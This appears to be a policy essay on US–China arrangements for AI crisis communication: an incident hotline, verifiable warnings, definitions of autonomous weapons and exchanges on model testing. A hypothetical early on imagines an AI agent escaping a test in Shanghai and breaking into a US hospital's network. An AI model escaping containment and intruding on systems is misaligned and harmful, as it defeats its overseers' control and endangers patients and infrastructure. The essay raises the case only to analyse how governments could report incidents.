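A hotline helps only if both sides answer it, and China has not always done so. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The planned AI channel also lacks basic rules. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by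 mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A warning about an AI accident is more useful if it includes details the other government can check. If an AI agent escaped from a test in Shanghai and broke into an American hospital's network, Washington might mistake this for an attack. If Beijing called within an hour and listed the addresses the agent was using and the flaw it exploited, American engineers could confirm the details and block the agent. They still could not be sure that the escape was an accident. The government giving the warning would also have to admit a failure and reveal something about the agent's abilities, so both governments would be least willing to report accidents with military systems.

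American officials have also raised the idea of asking AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The labs may notice problems with a model's behavior before their governments do. But the labs compete with one another, and they often cannot see how an army uses a model once it runs on military computers.

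The two governments are far apart on what counts as an autonomous weapon, even though definitions look like the easiest of these measures to agree on. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, China described the autonomous weapons it would ban as lethal, free of human intervention throughout their mission, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn beyond what people expect. A drone that hunts tanks by itself but can be recalled would fall outside that description, yet it is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. If Washington and Beijing agreed to "limit autonomous weapons" without settling on a definition, American officials could consider such a drone a violation while Chinese officials considered it permitted.

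The United States and China have had trouble agreeing even on what to call the technology. The White House said in September that both sides would use Trump's term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement on the same agreement called it AI. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a more serious difference after the May summit, when both governments spoke of "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. She called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Such ambiguity can help leaders conclude a summit, but an officer deciding whether a drone may fire needs precise terms.

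Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in charge. A good precedent dates from the early 1960s, when American officials publicly described the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that Moscow would adopt them. A lock makes a weapon safer from misuse without making it more destructive, but sharing AI tests can carry more risk. A test that shows when targeting software mistakes a school for a barracks could protect civilians, but one that shows how jamming confuses the software would help the rival build a better weapon. The Pentagon could probably share methods for checking whether operators trust a machine too much, but it would keep most of the rest secret.

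### What happens when the next alarm comes

These measures would help most with alarms about incidents, such as a hacking attack of unclear origin or a drone that crosses a border, but would do little about alarms over capability. DeepSeek's R1 was a successful product launch, so Beijing would have had nothing to report through an incident channel. Regular exchanges on testing might have made R1 less surprising, but only if Chinese officials had known how good it was and been willing to say so. The DeepSeek ban and most of the other reactive decisions since 2017 would probably have happened even with these measures.

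Talks could also cause new alarm. Once Washington believes that China has promised to keep humans involved, it might see a video of a PLA swarm choosing its own targets as evidence of cheating as well as technical progress. Without an agreed text or shared definitions, neither government could easily show that it had kept its word.

The record suggests that contacts between the two countries are easily cut off when tension is high. After Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, Beijing canceled several sets of military talks, and the two sides agreed to resume high-level military contacts only in November 2023. For those 15 months, officials had fewer ways to clear up misunderstandings at a time when misunderstandings were more likely. The present calm is also fragile. In September the presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, and analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile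 truce* (2026) named new American chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as threats to it.

Some arrangements between rivals have survived periods of severe tension. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous maneuvers at sea, and their naval officers kept meeting to review it through the invasion of Afghanistan and the tensions of the early 1980s. The agreement was narrow, professionals ran it, and both navies benefited from avoiding collisions. Unofficial contacts can also last. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on Edelman's seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security, a period that includes the break after Pelosi's visit.

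This history supports Walkinshaw's idea of permanent talks over occasional announcements by presidents. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly write that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the September agreements on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable. But Beijing has cut off military contacts when angry, and a permanent schedule would not stop it from doing so again. Congress could fund American staff for the channel, but it cannot make Chinese officials respond.

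### Signs that the Shenzhen understanding matters

The simplest sign would be a Chinese official repeating the military part in public. A joint text would be better, especially if it specified whether a person must approve each target or only the launch. China's foreign ministry said in September that it would continue the dialogue with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). If Beijing proposed the same wording on military decisions at the UN, breaking its promise could embarrass it in front of many governments.

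Both armies already say that humans are in charge, so the understanding has an effect only if it changes what at least one of them does. A new version of US Directive 3000.09 could require a person to approve major attacks and remove the waiver for such cases. For China, researchers could compare the PLA's requests to vendors from before and after November 2026. If many more of them asked for an operator's confirmation, a way to recall drones or a record of who approved a strike, that would be fairly good evidence that an instruction had reached the people who buy weapons. The evidence would be stronger if the new requirements made the systems slower or more expensive.

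An earlier test is whether either government uses the incident channel to report an embarrassing failure that the other did not already know about. Such a report would be better evidence of cooperation than another summit statement, particularly if it came during a dispute over Taiwan or chips. If one government learned of a serious incident on the other side from the news, the September agreement would have failed at its main task, and there would be little reason to expect more from the looser promise made in Shenzhen.
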